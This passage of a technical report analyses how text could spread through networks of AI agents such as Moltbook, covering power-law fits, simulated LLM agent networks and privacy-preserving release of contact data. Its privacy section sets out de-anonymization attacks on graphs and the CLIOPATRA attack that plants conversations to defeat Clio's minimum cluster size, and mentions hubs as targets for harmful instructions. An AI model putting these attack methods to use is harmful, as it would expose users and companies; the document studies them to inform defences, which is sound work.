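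The analyst therefore needs to test the fit. Clauset and colleagues generate a few thousand artificial datasets from the fitted curve, fit a new power law to each, and calculate the distance between each dataset and its own curve. The p-value is the share of artificial datasets that lie further from their curves than the real data do from theirs. They reject the power law if p is 0.1 or less. In a small sample, a high p-value is little evidence for a power law. With 100 values, the average p-value for data from two other distributions was also above 0.1. The distance is also insensitive to differences at the far end of the tail, where the hubs are.

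The last step is to compare the power law with alternatives. One is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the degrees follow a bell curve. Another is the truncated power law, which multiplies k^(−α) by e^(−λk) and so makes degrees far above 1/λ very rare. The analyst calculates how probable the data are under each curve, takes the logarithm of the ratio, and tests whether it differs from zero by more than chance could explain. If it doesn't, the analyst cannot tell from the data which curve fits better. Clauset and colleagues warn that two curves that fit equally well over the observed range can differ greatly beyond it.

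### The exponents for Moltbook

Studies of Moltbook report exponents from 1.43 to 2.83:

| Source | Quantity | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Sodano and colleagues | comments received per agent | 1.43 |
| Sodano and colleagues | distinct commenters per agent | 1.53 |
| *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* | posts per community | 1.54 |
| Holtz | posts and comments written per agent | 1.70 |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | agents active in the same bursts | 1.95 |
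| *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* | comments per post, from 100 comments up | 2.22 |
| *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* | subscribers per community | 2.40 |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | links in the agent–post graph | 2.77 |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | links in the graph of communities | 2.83 |

Only the 1.53 describes a degree in the contact graph, where it is the exponent of the out-degree.

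Much of the spread in reported exponents comes from the choice of quantity measured. Holtz reports an exponent of 1.70 for activity rather than contacts. Sodano and colleagues got 1.53 for distinct commenters and 1.43 for comments, using the same data and the same cut-off. In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, which now covers eight months of the site, the exponents for posts and subscribers per community differ by almost 0.9. Hou and Ji found that the number of agents an account comments on has a broader tail than the number that comment on it, so even replies have no single exponent.

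The estimate of 1.95 from Mukherjee and colleagues comes from a graph that links agents if they acted on the same post or comment within a few minutes of each other. A burst of 50 agents therefore gives each of them 49 links, even if none of them read another's text. The p-values for the three power-law fits are 0.00, 0.01 and 0.02, so all three fail by the rule of Clauset and colleagues. Mukherjee and colleagues also advise against claiming a pure power law.

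The sample also affects which distribution fits best. For comments per post, *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* found an exponent of about 2.0 and a clean power law in the launch phase, but a lognormal or a truncated power law fitted better over the full eight months. No two studies in the table fitted the same quantity, so nobody can tell how much of the remaining spread comes from missing comments.

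The cut-off may have an even larger effect. Sodano and colleagues used a cut-off of 1, so their power law must describe every agent that received a comment. With an exponent of 1.53, nearly 70% of these agents would have five commenters or fewer. But the median in their data is 6, so at most half do. This gap explains their reported Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance of about 0.19. With tens of thousands of agents, chance alone would produce a distance below 0.01. They conclude that the network is not strictly a power law.

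The low cut-off can also make the estimated exponent of the tail too low. Suppose the share of agents with degree k is proportional to (k + 9)^(−2.5). High degrees then follow a power law with exponent 2.5, low degrees are much more evenly spread, and the median is 6, as in the Moltbook data. Fitting a power law to this distribution gives an exponent of about 1.4 with a cut-off of 1, and about 2.4 with a cut-off of 100, which keeps only 2.6% of the agents. The exponent of 1.53 is thus compatible with a much thinner tail, and its standard error of roughly 0.003 does not reflect this uncertainty.

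### Why an exponent below 2 cannot last

If the exponent is 2 or less, the mean degree grows without limit as the maximum degree rises. The curve that Sodano and colleagues fitted gives a mean of about 22 if no agent has more than 1,031 commenters, the largest number in their data, where the actual mean is 14.4. The fitted mean rises to 190 if degrees go up to 100,000, and to 560 if they go up to a million. Every contact has a reader as well as a source, so in that last case the average agent would also have to read 560 others.

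*All scale-free networks are sparse* (Del Genio, Gross and Bassler, 2011) shows that no large two-way network can have a power-law degree distribution with an exponent between 0 and 2 unless degrees have an upper limit. Without one, the two largest degrees both grow in proportion to the number of nodes, and so does the number of nodes with only one link. The largest hub uses up the nodes with one link, which leaves too few partners for the second-largest hub.

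Del Genio and colleagues point out that a fit to a small network can give an exponent below 2. As the network grows or more data come in, either the exponent must rise above 2 or an upper limit on the number of contacts must appear. An analyst who finds an exponent of 1.5 in a crawl should therefore not extend the curve to a larger population.

### How the largest degree changes the threshold

Even with an exponent above 2, the threshold depends heavily on where the degrees stop. For exponents between 2 and 3, the mean settles down as the largest degree k_max rises, but the second moment keeps growing. With an exponent of 2.5, and treating degrees as continuous, the threshold for two-way contacts is

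λc = 1 / √(k_min × k_max)

If the smallest degree is 1, this gives 0.032 when degrees stop at 1,000 and 0.0032 when they stop at 100,000. Adding up whole-number degrees instead gives slightly higher values:

| Exponent | Threshold if degrees stop at 1,000 | Threshold if degrees stop at 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.0029 | 0.00003 |
| 2.1 | 0.010 | 0.0002 |
| 2.5 | 0.041 | 0.0041 |
| 2.9 | 0.17 | 0.079 |

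If the largest degree is 1,000, mistaking an exponent of 2.5 for 2.1 changes the threshold by a factor of four. Mistaking a largest degree of 100,000 for 1,000 changes it by a factor of ten when the exponent is 2.5 and almost 50 when it is 2.1.

The largest degree usually rises with the number of agents. For an exponent of 2.5, the formula of Del Genio and colleagues gives an expected largest degree of about 290 among 10,000 agents and 6,300 among a million. If the degree distribution is cut off at those values, the threshold falls from about 0.076 to 0.016 with the same exponent. A company that measures a trial with 10,000 agents can therefore expect a lower threshold after a full launch.

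Only the size of the population limits an agent's out-degree, because any number of agents can read one popular page. In-degree is also limited by how much an agent can read in the chosen window. If no agent reads text from more than 50 others in that window, the average of in-degree times out-degree is at most 50 times the mean degree. The threshold for one-way contacts is then at least 1/50, or 0.02, however many readers the most popular author has. A limit on reading is therefore more informative about the threshold than an exponent for readership.

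The same reasoning works for two-way contacts, where the threshold always lies between 1 divided by the largest degree and 1 divided by the mean degree. *Emergent Social Structures in Autonomous AI Agent Networks* (2026) analyzed 626 agents on the Pilot Protocol, where agents set up trust links with one another. The best fit was a truncated power law with an exponent of about 2.1, but the paper reports that the network is too small to identify the distribution. Excluding self-links, the mean degree is 5.0 and the largest is 39. If text could pass both ways along every trust link, the threshold would be between 0.026 and 0.2, whatever the shape of the distribution.

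### Are power-law networks common?

An analyst with little data may want to assume a power law because so many other networks are said to have one. Network scientists disagree about whether that is true. Broido and Clauset (2019), in *Scale-free networks are rare*, applied the method of Clauset and colleagues to 928 networks from biology, technology, transport and social life. ("Scale-free" is another name for a power-law degree distribution.) They converted each network into one or more simple graphs and sorted the networks by strength of evidence:

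| Category | Main requirements | Share of networks |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest | p is at least 0.1 for half of the graphs | 29% |
| Weak | also at least 50 nodes above the cut-off | 19% |
| Strong | also an exponent between 2 and 3, and no alternative fits better | 10% |
| Strongest | the strong requirements for 90% of the graphs | 4% |

About half of the networks (49%) showed no evidence of a power law, not even the indirect kind, where a power law fits badly but no worse than the alternatives. The lognormal fitted at least as well as the power law in 88% of cases.

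Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018), in *Scale-Free Networks Well Done*, object to testing for an exact power law above the cut-off, because real processes are noisy and even the best-known model of how hubs form does not produce an exact power law. They allow the power law to be multiplied by any function that changes very slowly at high degrees, such as a logarithm. They then estimate the exponent with three methods that use only the largest values. Whatever the function is, all three give the right answer in large enough samples. A network counts as a power law if all three methods put the exponent below 5. Of the undirected networks they examined, 49% passed. Of the directed networks, 82% passed for in-degree or out-degree, but 24% passed for both.

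Voitalov and colleagues argue that no finite dataset can test for a power law in this broader sense, so they do not calculate p-values. In one of their examples, a truncated power law looks like an ordinary one until the sample is well above c^(α − 1), where α is the exponent and c is the degree where truncation begins. For an exponent of 2.5 and truncation at 1,000, that is about 32,000 agents, more than in most of the Moltbook crawls.

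*True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (2019) examines how the degree distribution changes across random subsets of a network's nodes, and finds that many networks behave as power-law networks of limited size should. It also warns that the standard tests can wrongly reject a power law, especially when the degrees of connected nodes are correlated, as they are on Moltbook. In *Rare and everywhere*, Holme (2019) thinks clearer terminology would settle much of the controversy.

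Neither label is enough to determine the epidemic threshold. A network with an exponent of 4 counts as a power law under Voitalov and colleagues' definition, but its second moment stays bounded as the network grows, so its threshold does not approach zero. A lognormal network is not scale-free under Broido and Clauset's definition, but its threshold can be very low. One lognormal distribution that Clauset and colleagues used in their tests has a median of only about 1.3, but in a very large population its threshold would be about 0.002, a twentieth of the threshold for a power law with an exponent of 2.5 cut off at 1,000.

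### What to report

If the data include every agent's degree, the analyst can calculate the threshold directly, without a curve. Otherwise, the most useful number is the second moment (or, for one-way contacts, the average of in-degree times out-degree) with its uncertainty. For example, if a company examines the complete logs of 1,000 agents drawn at random from the example network, the sample will usually contain 4 to 16 hubs. Over that range, the estimated second moment rises from 59 to 189, and the estimated threshold falls from 0.074 to 0.030.

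Studies should report the largest observed degree along with the number of agents, the time window, and any known limit on how many others an agent can read or reach. Readers can then check whether an extrapolated curve extends to degrees that no agent could have.

A report of a fitted curve should include the cut-off, the number of agents above it, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, the p-value, and comparisons with a lognormal and a truncated power law. The analyst should also calculate the threshold under each curve that the data do not rule out, up to the largest possible degree. If these thresholds differ by a factor of ten, the analyst has to look for more hubs, because estimating the exponent more precisely from the same agents would not narrow the range.

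## Testing an estimate on simulated agent populations

Nobody can compare an estimated threshold for deployed agents with the true one, because nobody has their complete contact graph. In a simulation, the researcher has every contact, and can generate a network with known degrees, hide part of it, and check whether an estimator recovers the degrees. Some researchers also let simulated agents choose their own contacts and treat the resulting degrees as evidence of how agents behave. Simulations are much better suited to checking estimators than to predicting the degrees of deployed agents.

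### How simulated agents choose contacts

Most studies grow a network one agent at a time, with each new agent reading a list of existing agents and picking some to link to. De Marzo, Pietronero and Garcia (2023) did this with GPT-3.5 in *Emergence of Scale-Free Networks in Social Interactions among Large Language Models*. Their list gave each agent's random three-character name and number of links. Nearly all new agents chose the same few agents.

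The researchers then hid the link counts in some runs. In others they reshuffled the names before each choice, so that no agent could benefit from a name the model happened to favour:

| Link counts | Names | Resulting network |
|---|---|---|
| shown | fixed | a handful of agents have almost all the links |
| hidden | fixed | a broad range of degrees, because the model prefers certain names |
| shown | reshuffled | close to a power law, with an exponent of 1.93 ± 0.12 |
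| hidden | reshuffled | a random network without hubs |

The prompt told each new agent to make the same number of links, m, so the mean degree stays near 2m as the network grows. An exponent below 2 would require the mean degree to keep rising, so it could not last, although the error range here includes values above 2.

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *Homophily-Induced Emergence of Biased Structures in LLM-Based Multi-Agent AI Systems*, had agents joining a network choose which existing members to link to. They collected more than a million of these choices from four models: Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 4 Scout. Each newcomer saw a random sample of 10 or 50 existing members with their link counts. In networks of 1,500 agents where newcomers saw only the link counts, all four models tended to pick the best-connected members.

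In networks of 350 agents, the list also showed one attribute of each agent, such as age or political orientation, and the models often preferred agents like themselves. GPT-4o Mini linked almost only to agents with the same attribute in nearly every case, while Gemini 1.5 Flash showed the weakest preference for them. Political orientation divided the networks most. When the attribute was gender, male agents chose female agents more often than the reverse, so female agents ended up with more links. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert compare degree distributions only by plotting them, and caution that confirming a power law would take far larger networks, perhaps with millions of nodes.

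Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) had agents recruit partners for answering questions and for debates in *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*. The two types of agent differed in model or assigned role. At each of 100 steps, a program proposed three contacts, and in half the steps it also added a new agent. For each contact, one agent wrote a pitch. The other saw the pitch, both agents' roles and model names, and the first agent's evidence, then decided whether to accept and how much to exchange.

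Stronger models usually sent more text relative to what they received. But agents in the "Explainer" role had a higher ratio than "Verifiers", even when the Verifiers ran on a stronger model. These are ratios of traffic, not degrees. Zhang and Krishnamurthy plot the in-degrees and out-degrees and describe them as heavy-tailed, but give no exponent or second moment.

Their networks were also very small. The abstract mentions 100 agents, but the settings imply about 54 (four at the start and about 50 newcomers), so the 300 proposed contacts could give each agent at most 5.6 readers on average. The program favoured whichever type had more traffic so far, which built in part of the rich-get-richer effect. Within a type it picked agents at random, so an agent's own popularity did not bring it more proposals.

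Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, dropped the list of candidates. They gave each of 50 agents a persona (a description of a character), a memory, and access to a public feed, private messages and group workspaces. The agents had no task. They woke when a notification arrived or after 30 minutes of inactivity, and could then read, post, send messages, write to memory or stop. The researchers ran the simulation ten times from the same starting point, for 700 hours in total.

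Two agents were in contact in a given hour if either messaged, mentioned or read the other. The graph therefore includes the silent readers that a crawl of Moltbook misses. Agents contacted many others in the first hours and far fewer later. The average agent had 3.2 partners with whom it was in contact for at least seven hours in a row. With the same personas but a different model, the average was 2.6 for Llama 4 Scout, 23 for GLM-4.5-Air and 39 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, out of 49 possible partners. The GLM-4.5-Air and Gemini figures each come from a single run.

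If text could pass both ways along these lasting contacts, the threshold would be at most 1 divided by the average number of partners. This upper limit is 0.31 with the original model and twelve times lower, 0.026, with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Changing only the personas can also have a large effect. The original model's agents had 13 lasting partners when their personas were drawn from one set of survey answers by real people.

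### Why these degrees do not transfer

The length of the candidate list limits how large a hub can become. Suppose every newcomer who sees a certain early agent links to it. In a network that grows to 1,500 agents, that agent would end up with about 60 contacts if each newcomer saw 10 members, about 220 if each saw 50, and nearly 1,500 if each saw everyone.

The prompt also affects which links agents form. *Network Formation and Dynamics Among Multi-LLMs* (2024) found fewer highly connected agents when the prompt set the network in a school. Alisch and colleagues argue that agents choose contacts by their attributes when a menu lists those attributes, and by what others express when they have to meet through conversation. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), a critique of such simulations, objects to giving agents everybody's link counts, which real participants would not know. It repeats the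 2023 experiment with 300 agents, varied profiles and hidden link counts.

Memory can change an agent's behaviour even when its persona stays the same. Alisch and colleagues exchanged the memories and conversation histories of two active agents in a running world. Over the next 24 hours, one of the agents sent 1,148 messages directed at particular agents, compared with 53 in a copy of the world without the exchange. An experiment that starts every agent with an empty memory may therefore poorly predict the behaviour of agents that have been running for months.

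Small populations also limit how low the threshold can go. An agent in a world of 50 has at most 49 contacts, so the threshold for two-way contacts cannot fall below 1/49, or about 0.020. The hubs of the example network have 104 contacts each, so they could not exist in a world that small.

The most important difference is probably that owners decide most of a deployed agent's contacts. Zhang and Krishnamurthy note that multi-agent systems often rely on predefined roles, fixed workflows or centrally specified ways of communicating. A billing agent reads the support agent's tickets because someone connected both to the ticket system, regardless of whether either agent would have chosen the contact. Alisch and colleagues expect broader networks where agents share a task or have roles that require coordination.

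Simulations can still show which rules produce hubs, as the 2023 experiment did by changing one feature of the interface at a time. All four models that Mehdizadeh and Hilbert tested also tended to choose the best-connected agent, which is a reason to expect hubs wherever agents pick tools or other agents from a directory that displays the number of users. The operator of such a directory could test this prediction by hiding the numbers from a random half of the agents. Researchers would still have to measure how large the hubs are.

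### Testing an estimator on a known network

Testing an estimator does not require language models. Any program that can generate a network and delete records will do. For the example network of 10,000 agents, the steps are:

1. Generate the network. Give 9,900 agents four loose ends each and 100 agents 104 each, and join the 50,000 ends in random pairs. Roughly 150 of the 25,000 pairs will link an agent to itself or repeat an existing contact, mostly among the hubs. Swap partners with other random pairs until none of these remain. Deleting them instead would lower the hubs' degrees.
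2. Record the truth: a mean degree of 5, a second moment of 124 and a threshold of 0.040.
3. Delete data in the way that a real source loses it.
4. Run the estimator on the remaining data, with only the information that an analyst would have.
5. Record the estimated second moment and threshold, then start again from step 1, perhaps 1,000 times.

The table shows the estimates that the corrections for incomplete data would give on large samples. In the row for capped comments, contacts run one way and each agent has as many readers as sources, so the second moment is the average of in-degree times out-degree.

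| Gap in the data | What the estimator assumes | Second moment | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the truth) | | 124 | 0.040 |
| One of three providers is visible, and contacts ignore provider | a third of its agents' contacts are visible | 124 | 0.040 |
| One of three providers is visible, but 60% of contacts stay within a provider | a third of its agents' contacts are visible | 395 | 0.023 |
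| Comments are capped, so each author has at most 20 recorded readers | every contact has the same 83% coverage | 44 | 0.114 |
| Sampling by call, with calls proportional to contacts | calls are proportional to contacts | 124 | 0.040 |
| Sampling by call, with every agent making equally many calls | calls are proportional to contacts | 20 | 0.20 |

The estimators succeed wherever the gap matches their assumption, as expected, because their formulas come from those same assumptions. Such a test can reveal programming errors and show how noisy the estimate is, but little else. The rows where the gap doesn't match are more informative. Customers who keep all their agents with one provider would make the network look more vulnerable than it is, while capped comments make it look less vulnerable.

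The simulated networks should also vary in shape. Suppose one ordinary agent in the example network has 2,000 contacts instead of four. The true threshold falls to about 0.010. A random 10% sample of agents leaves this agent out nine times in ten, and the corrected estimate is then still about 0.04, four times too high.

### Which errors disqualify a method

An analyst should set the acceptable error before running the test. A useful method must do much better than the equal-degree assumption, which is off by a factor of five in the example network. Overestimating the threshold gives false reassurance, so one reasonable rule is to reject a method for a given data source if its estimate is more than twice the true threshold in over 5% of repetitions.

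The correction based on pairs of contacts passes this test for a random 10% sample of agents. It generally needs at least five hubs in the sample to stay within a factor of two, and about 98% of samples have that many. Other chance variation causes some failures too, but the total failure rate should still be a few percent. In a 1% sample, which usually contains one hub or none, the correction fails more than half the time.

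An error that does not shrink as the data grow should also disqualify a method. More data from the source with capped comments would only bring the corrected estimate closer to 0.114, which is wrong and little better than the 0.136 from the uncorrected data. The analyst should also check the error ranges. If a method's 95% ranges contain the true threshold in only 60% of repetitions, its results will look far more certain than they are.

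These tests need many repetitions. With only 20 runs, there is a 36% chance of never seeing a failure that occurs in 5% of runs. Small sets of runs can also miss a real pattern. In ten simulated worlds, Alisch and colleagues found 23 pairs of agents that formed a lasting contact in at least four worlds, about twice as many as expected by chance given each agent's number of partners. They could not reliably detect this effect in random sets of five of those worlds.

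A network of randomly joined ends also lacks features of real logs, such as repeated messages, the order of events, and agents that read without replying. A recorded world of language-model agents has all of these and could serve as a second test. For instance, one could delete the reads, which a crawl would miss, and run the estimator on the remaining posts and messages. The world of Alisch and colleagues would suit this, although it is too small to contain large hubs. Its platform is proprietary, and outsiders have to ask the researchers for the analysis scripts and derived data.

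## Sharing contact data without exposing users

Anyone may publish a simulated network, but real contact logs belong to model providers, platforms and companies, and they record what customers do. For example, a company's finance agent might start receiving text every day from the agents of a law firm that handles insolvencies. A competitor who can identify both nodes could infer, without reading any messages, that the company may be insolvent, something neither firm would announce.

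The number of contacts can be sensitive too. *De-anonymizing Social Networks* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2009) gives the example of a network of sexual relationships. For AI agents, the number of contacts each of a company's agents has would show how far the company has automated its customer service, and a list of the agents with the most contacts would show an attacker where to place a harmful instruction.

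### Finding people in a graph without names

The usual precaution is to replace every name with a random number and publish the rest of the graph. Backstrom, Dwork and Kleinberg (2007), in *Wherefore Art Thou R3579X?*, showed how an attacker can still identify chosen users. Before the data are published, the attacker registers a few accounts, links them to one another in a random pattern, and links each target to a different combination of them. After publication, the attacker searches the graph for the pattern and follows its outgoing links to the targets.

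In a network of 4.4 million accounts, seven planted accounts exposed 70 users on average, and the attacker could then look up whether any two of those users were linked (2,415 pairs). The attack is easier if the links have a direction, as they must in a contact graph.

Narayanan and Shmatikov doubted that attacks using fake accounts would work on a large scale, because real users seldom link back to such accounts, which makes a group of them easy to spot. This defence is probably weaker for agents, since a support agent answers everyone who writes to it.

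Their own attack uses a second network with some of the same members, a few of them already matched in both, and doesn't require planting anything. For each unmatched account in one network, the program counts how many of its neighbours are already matched to neighbours of each account in the other. It accepts the best candidate only if it is clearly ahead of the second best, and each accepted match makes later ones easier.

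In "De-anonymizing Social Networks" (2009), Narayanan and Shmatikov used the contacts of 3.3 million Flickr accounts to identify users in an anonymized graph of 224,000 Twitter accounts, starting from 150 matched pairs. Among the users known to be on both sites, their algorithm identified 30.8% correctly and 12.1% wrongly, and left the rest unmatched. These shares give more weight to users with more links. The algorithm made these matches even though less than 15% of these users' relationships were the same on both sites. In other tests, random changes to the links reduced the share of correct matches but did not stop the attack.

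For agents, the comments on Moltbook or the x402 payment ledger could serve as the second network for matching names to a nameless contact graph, though nobody seems to have tried this. Agents that work only inside a company appear in neither, but the company's business partners know part of the graph from their own logs. Backstrom and colleagues found that most users could locate themselves in a nameless graph with the help of a few friends, and then see which of their neighbours were linked. A company could use its own agents in the same way to find its suppliers' other contacts.

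If a company runs thousands of identical copies of one agent, an attacker who knows that a node is one of those copies can learn any secret they all share, even without knowing which copy it is. Narayanan and Shmatikov make this point about any scheme that hides a person in a group whose members all share the same secret.

### Removing authors or small groups

*Moltbook Dataset with Annotations* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 44,376 Moltbook posts labelled by topic and toxicity, with each post's author removed to protect privacy. Removing the authors also removes the contact graph, and it may not hide them well, since anyone can search the site for the wording of a post that is still online.

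Model providers usually publish summaries of groups of conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system that Anthropic built for this and now calls Anthropic Insights. A model summarizes each conversation without private details, and the system clusters similar summaries and drops every cluster with too few accounts or conversations. A model then describes the remaining clusters, again without private details, and another check removes any description that still contains some. Private details include anything that could identify a small organization, such as a business with 15 people.

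In a test on 5,000 conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found no private information in the resulting clusters. They used layers of privacy safeguards rather than a formal guarantee because such guarantees are hard to apply to free text.

A minimum group size does no harm to a list of popular topics but badly distorts a degree distribution. Suppose a provider groups the agents of the example network by degree and suppresses every group smaller than 200. The 100 hubs disappear from the data, and the threshold calculated from it rises from 0.040 to 0.25. If the provider instead reports every degree above 50 as 50, the mean degree is 4.46, the second moment is about 41, and the calculated threshold is about 0.11.

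Suppression can also fail if published totals let readers work out the hidden values. If the provider publishes the total number of agents (10,000) and the sum of their degrees (50,000), a reader can subtract the 9,900 agents with degree 4 and their 39,600 contacts. That leaves 100 agents with 10,400 contacts, an average of 104 each. This reveals both the threshold and the fact the provider meant to hide. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) acknowledges that readers can sometimes recover suppressed counts by elimination, but treats this as a privacy harm only if it leads to facts about an identifiable person, small group or organization.

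A second weakness is that the rule counts members regardless of who controls them. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested this on a local copy of Clio with invented medical chats. Planted conversations brought the cluster containing one target's chat up to the minimum size, and the cluster's description often revealed the target's illness. The same attack would work on degrees. If an attacker runs 199 agents with 150 contacts each, the group with degree 150 appears in the published table only if another agent also has 150.

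Anthropic calls the attack possible but impractical, because it publishes the sampling period only after a study and the planted conversations would have to be selected by random sampling and pass human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn about a study in advance.

Anthropic also had specialists at Imperial College London spend two weeks trying to identify users from published clusters. They identified nobody, but linked one cluster to a popular open-source tool. Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially as a result. Higher minimums are reasonable for privacy, but a tool used by many agents may be a shared resource, which is what researchers studying contacts look for.

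### Adding noise to protect one contact

Differential privacy requires some randomness in the published result, and its guarantee holds regardless of what the attacker knows or has planted. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard definition. For any two datasets that differ in one record, the probability of any result may differ by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small allowance δ that is often zero. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. At ε = 1 and δ = 0, the factor is about 2.7, so an attacker who is initially 50% sure that a record is in the data can become at most 73% sure.

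In a contact graph, the protected record can be one contact or one agent. The survey *Private Graph Data Release* (2021) distinguishes edge privacy, which protects the relationship between two nodes, from node privacy, which protects a node's existence and all its relationships.

A degree histogram lists how many agents have each degree, or number of contacts. Adding a contact between agents A and B moves each of them up one degree. Each move lowers one count by one and raises another by one, so the counts change by at most 4 in total. The provider protects the contact by adding Laplace noise (random numbers that are usually near zero) with a scale of 4/ε to every count. The noise has a standard deviation of √2 × 4/ε, or about 5.7 at ε = 1.

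This noise is small relative to a count of 100 hubs, but the provider must also add noise to the counts that are zero, and the second moment weights each count by the squared degree. A false count of 5 at degree 5,000 adds 12,500 to a second moment that should be 124.

The analyst could ignore all noisy counts below 50, since noise alone almost never gets that high. Any calculation on the noisy numbers keeps the privacy guarantee, as *Differentially private estimation in a class of directed network models* (2022) points out. The cutoff works well in the example network because all 100 hubs have the same degree. If they had 100 different degrees, it would remove them all and again give a threshold of about 0.25.

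### Protecting a whole agent

Edge privacy gives little protection to hubs. Hiding the existence of an agent with 104 contacts means hiding 104 edges at once, and at ε = 1 the guarantee for that many changes weakens to a factor of e^104. Node privacy would cover this case, but it would make the results much less accurate.

Removing one hub from the example network also lowers the degree of each of its 104 partners by one, so the counts change by up to 2 × 104 + 1 = 209. The noise has to be large enough to hide any possible agent, including one in contact with all 9,999 others. Removing that agent could change the counts by 19,999, so the noise on each count would have a standard deviation of about 28,300, nearly three times the number of agents in the network. The survey *Applications of Differential Privacy in Social Network Analysis* (2020) concludes that a degree histogram is not feasible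 under node privacy if the size of the graph has no limit.

The usual remedy is to limit the number of contacts per agent and delete the excess before adding noise. A limit of 50 reduces the possible change to about 101 and the standard deviation of the noise to about 143. That much noise still hides 100 hubs, and deleting the contacts moves the threshold to about 0.11 even before noise is added.

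### Releasing two sums

A provider could instead publish only the two sums used to calculate the threshold, the sum of the degrees and the sum of their squares, with noise added to each. *Estimating Power-Law Exponent with Edge Differential Privacy* (2026) does the same for the exponent of a power law, adding noise only to the few statistics that the estimate uses.

Adding or removing one contact changes the sum of the degrees by 2. If no agent has more than D contacts, it changes the sum of the squared degrees by at most 4D − 2. Removing an agent can change the two sums by up to 2D and 3D² − D, because each of its partners also loses a contact. The table gives the typical error (one standard deviation) in the second moment of the example network when the provider splits a total ε of 1 equally between the two sums.

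| Assumed largest degree D | Histogram, protecting one contact | Two sums, protecting one contact | Two sums, protecting one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 104 | 23% | 0.1% | 7% |
| 250 | 2 times the true value | 0.2% | 43% |
| 1,000 | 65 times | 0.9% | 7 times |
| 9,999 | 20,000 times | 9% | 680 times |

For protecting single contacts, two sums are clearly the better choice. Even without any limit on degrees, they would usually give a threshold between about 0.037 and 0.044. For protecting whole agents, the accuracy depends on D, the limit on degrees. The provider can't set D to the largest degree in the data, because publishing that number would reveal something about the agent that has it. D has to come from another source, such as a platform rule or the most text an agent can read in the chosen period. If D is too low, the provider must delete contacts and the estimated threshold comes out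 too high, and if D is too high, the noise hides the result.

For one-way contacts, the second sum adds up each agent's in-degree times its out-degree. Adding or removing one contact changes it by at most the source's in-degree plus the reader's out-degree.

Each repeated release also weakens the privacy guarantee. *Efficient Lipschitz Extensions for High-Dimensional Graph Statistics and Node Private Degree Distributions* (2015) explains that the combined ε of several private analyses of the same data is the sum of their individual ε values. If a provider publishes the two sums every month at ε = 1, the total ε for a contact that lasted all year is 12 by the end of the year.

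Counts of tools per agent need much less noise to protect. *Detecting Anomalous LAN Activities under Differential Privacy* (2022), which looks for unusual behaviour in a company network, uses a histogram in which removing one user changes a single count by one. The same is true of a histogram of tools per agent, because removing an agent doesn't change how many tools the others have.

Suppose 10,000 agents choose from 100 tools, and the second moment of the number of tools per agent is 60. One agent can change the sum of the squares by at most 100² = 10,000. At ε = 1, the noise in the published second moment would have a standard deviation of about 1.4. A registry that can tell its users apart could therefore publish this number alongside its install totals with very little loss of privacy.

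### Whose privacy?

A guarantee that protects one agent does not protect a company that runs a thousand of them. The differentially private successors of Clio have the same problem, because their guarantee covers one conversation and weakens for a user who has hundreds. The Google system that Liu and colleagues describe, for example, clusters conversations with a private algorithm, adds noise to each cluster's size, and drops clusters whose noisy size is too low. A model then writes the cluster descriptions from noisy keyword counts, without seeing the conversations at that stage.

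The system in *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) limits each user's total contribution. It measures how strongly the records express each concept on a predefined list. It adds up each user's records, scales the total down if it exceeds the limit, and then adds noise.

Such a list could contain "reads text from no other agent", "reads text from one to four others", and so on. This would give a distribution of in-degrees with a privacy guarantee for each user, or for each company if companies are the users. But the limit would shrink the share of the companies with the most agents. The system also classifies each record separately, so it could not show which readers are also widely read, information the one-way threshold requires.

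### Running the analysis inside the provider

Outsiders can also send their questions to the provider and receive only aggregate results. In a pilot that began in February 2026, researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR each wrote questions about roughly 250,000 conversations. Claude answered the questions for every conversation, and the researchers received the tallies and cluster descriptions. Anthropic could object to their findings only on grounds of privacy, misuse, confidential information or accuracy. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes this as the first time, to Anthropic's knowledge, that outsiders have run public independent studies on an AI company's usage data.

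One could ask how many different agents wrote the text that a session read. The tool tallies numerical answers, so this would give a rough in-degree distribution, but there are several obstacles:

- Anthropic left out Team, Enterprise and API customers, who probably run most of the agents that work with other companies' agents. (For its own study of agents in February, Anthropic did use its privacy tool on API data.)
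- Each study uses a random sample of conversations, which would rarely contain both ends of a contact, so Anthropic would have to match readers and writers before sampling.
- The minimum group size would remove the rare sessions with very many sources.
- The model answers whatever it is asked. Anthropic warns that a question should allow "n/a" as an answer, because Claude otherwise finds something to report in every conversation.

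Researchers can't check the answers to their questions, because they never see the conversations. In the pilot, they tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's data. For a contact study, planting contacts between test agents would be a better check.

Outsiders must also trust that the provider ran the analysis it described. Google reduces this problem in the system it uses to learn what people do with AI features on their devices. The system runs on secure hardware, which lets outsiders verify what program handles the data. A language model reads the data inside the hardware, and only differentially private totals come out (Tandon, 2026, *Toward Provably Private Insights into AI Use*). A program that matches text between agents could in principle run in the same kind of hardware.

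### Computing across providers

None of this covers contacts between agents from different providers. *Crypto-Assisted Graph Degree Sequence Release under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) studies a related problem, in which every user holds only their own list of contacts and nobody may see all the lists. Each user could add noise before sending anything, but the noise accumulates. If 10,000 agents each add noise to their own contact count, the noise in the total is 100 times as large as if one trusted party had added it once. The paper therefore combines noise with encryption and removes links so that no user has more than a set number of contacts.

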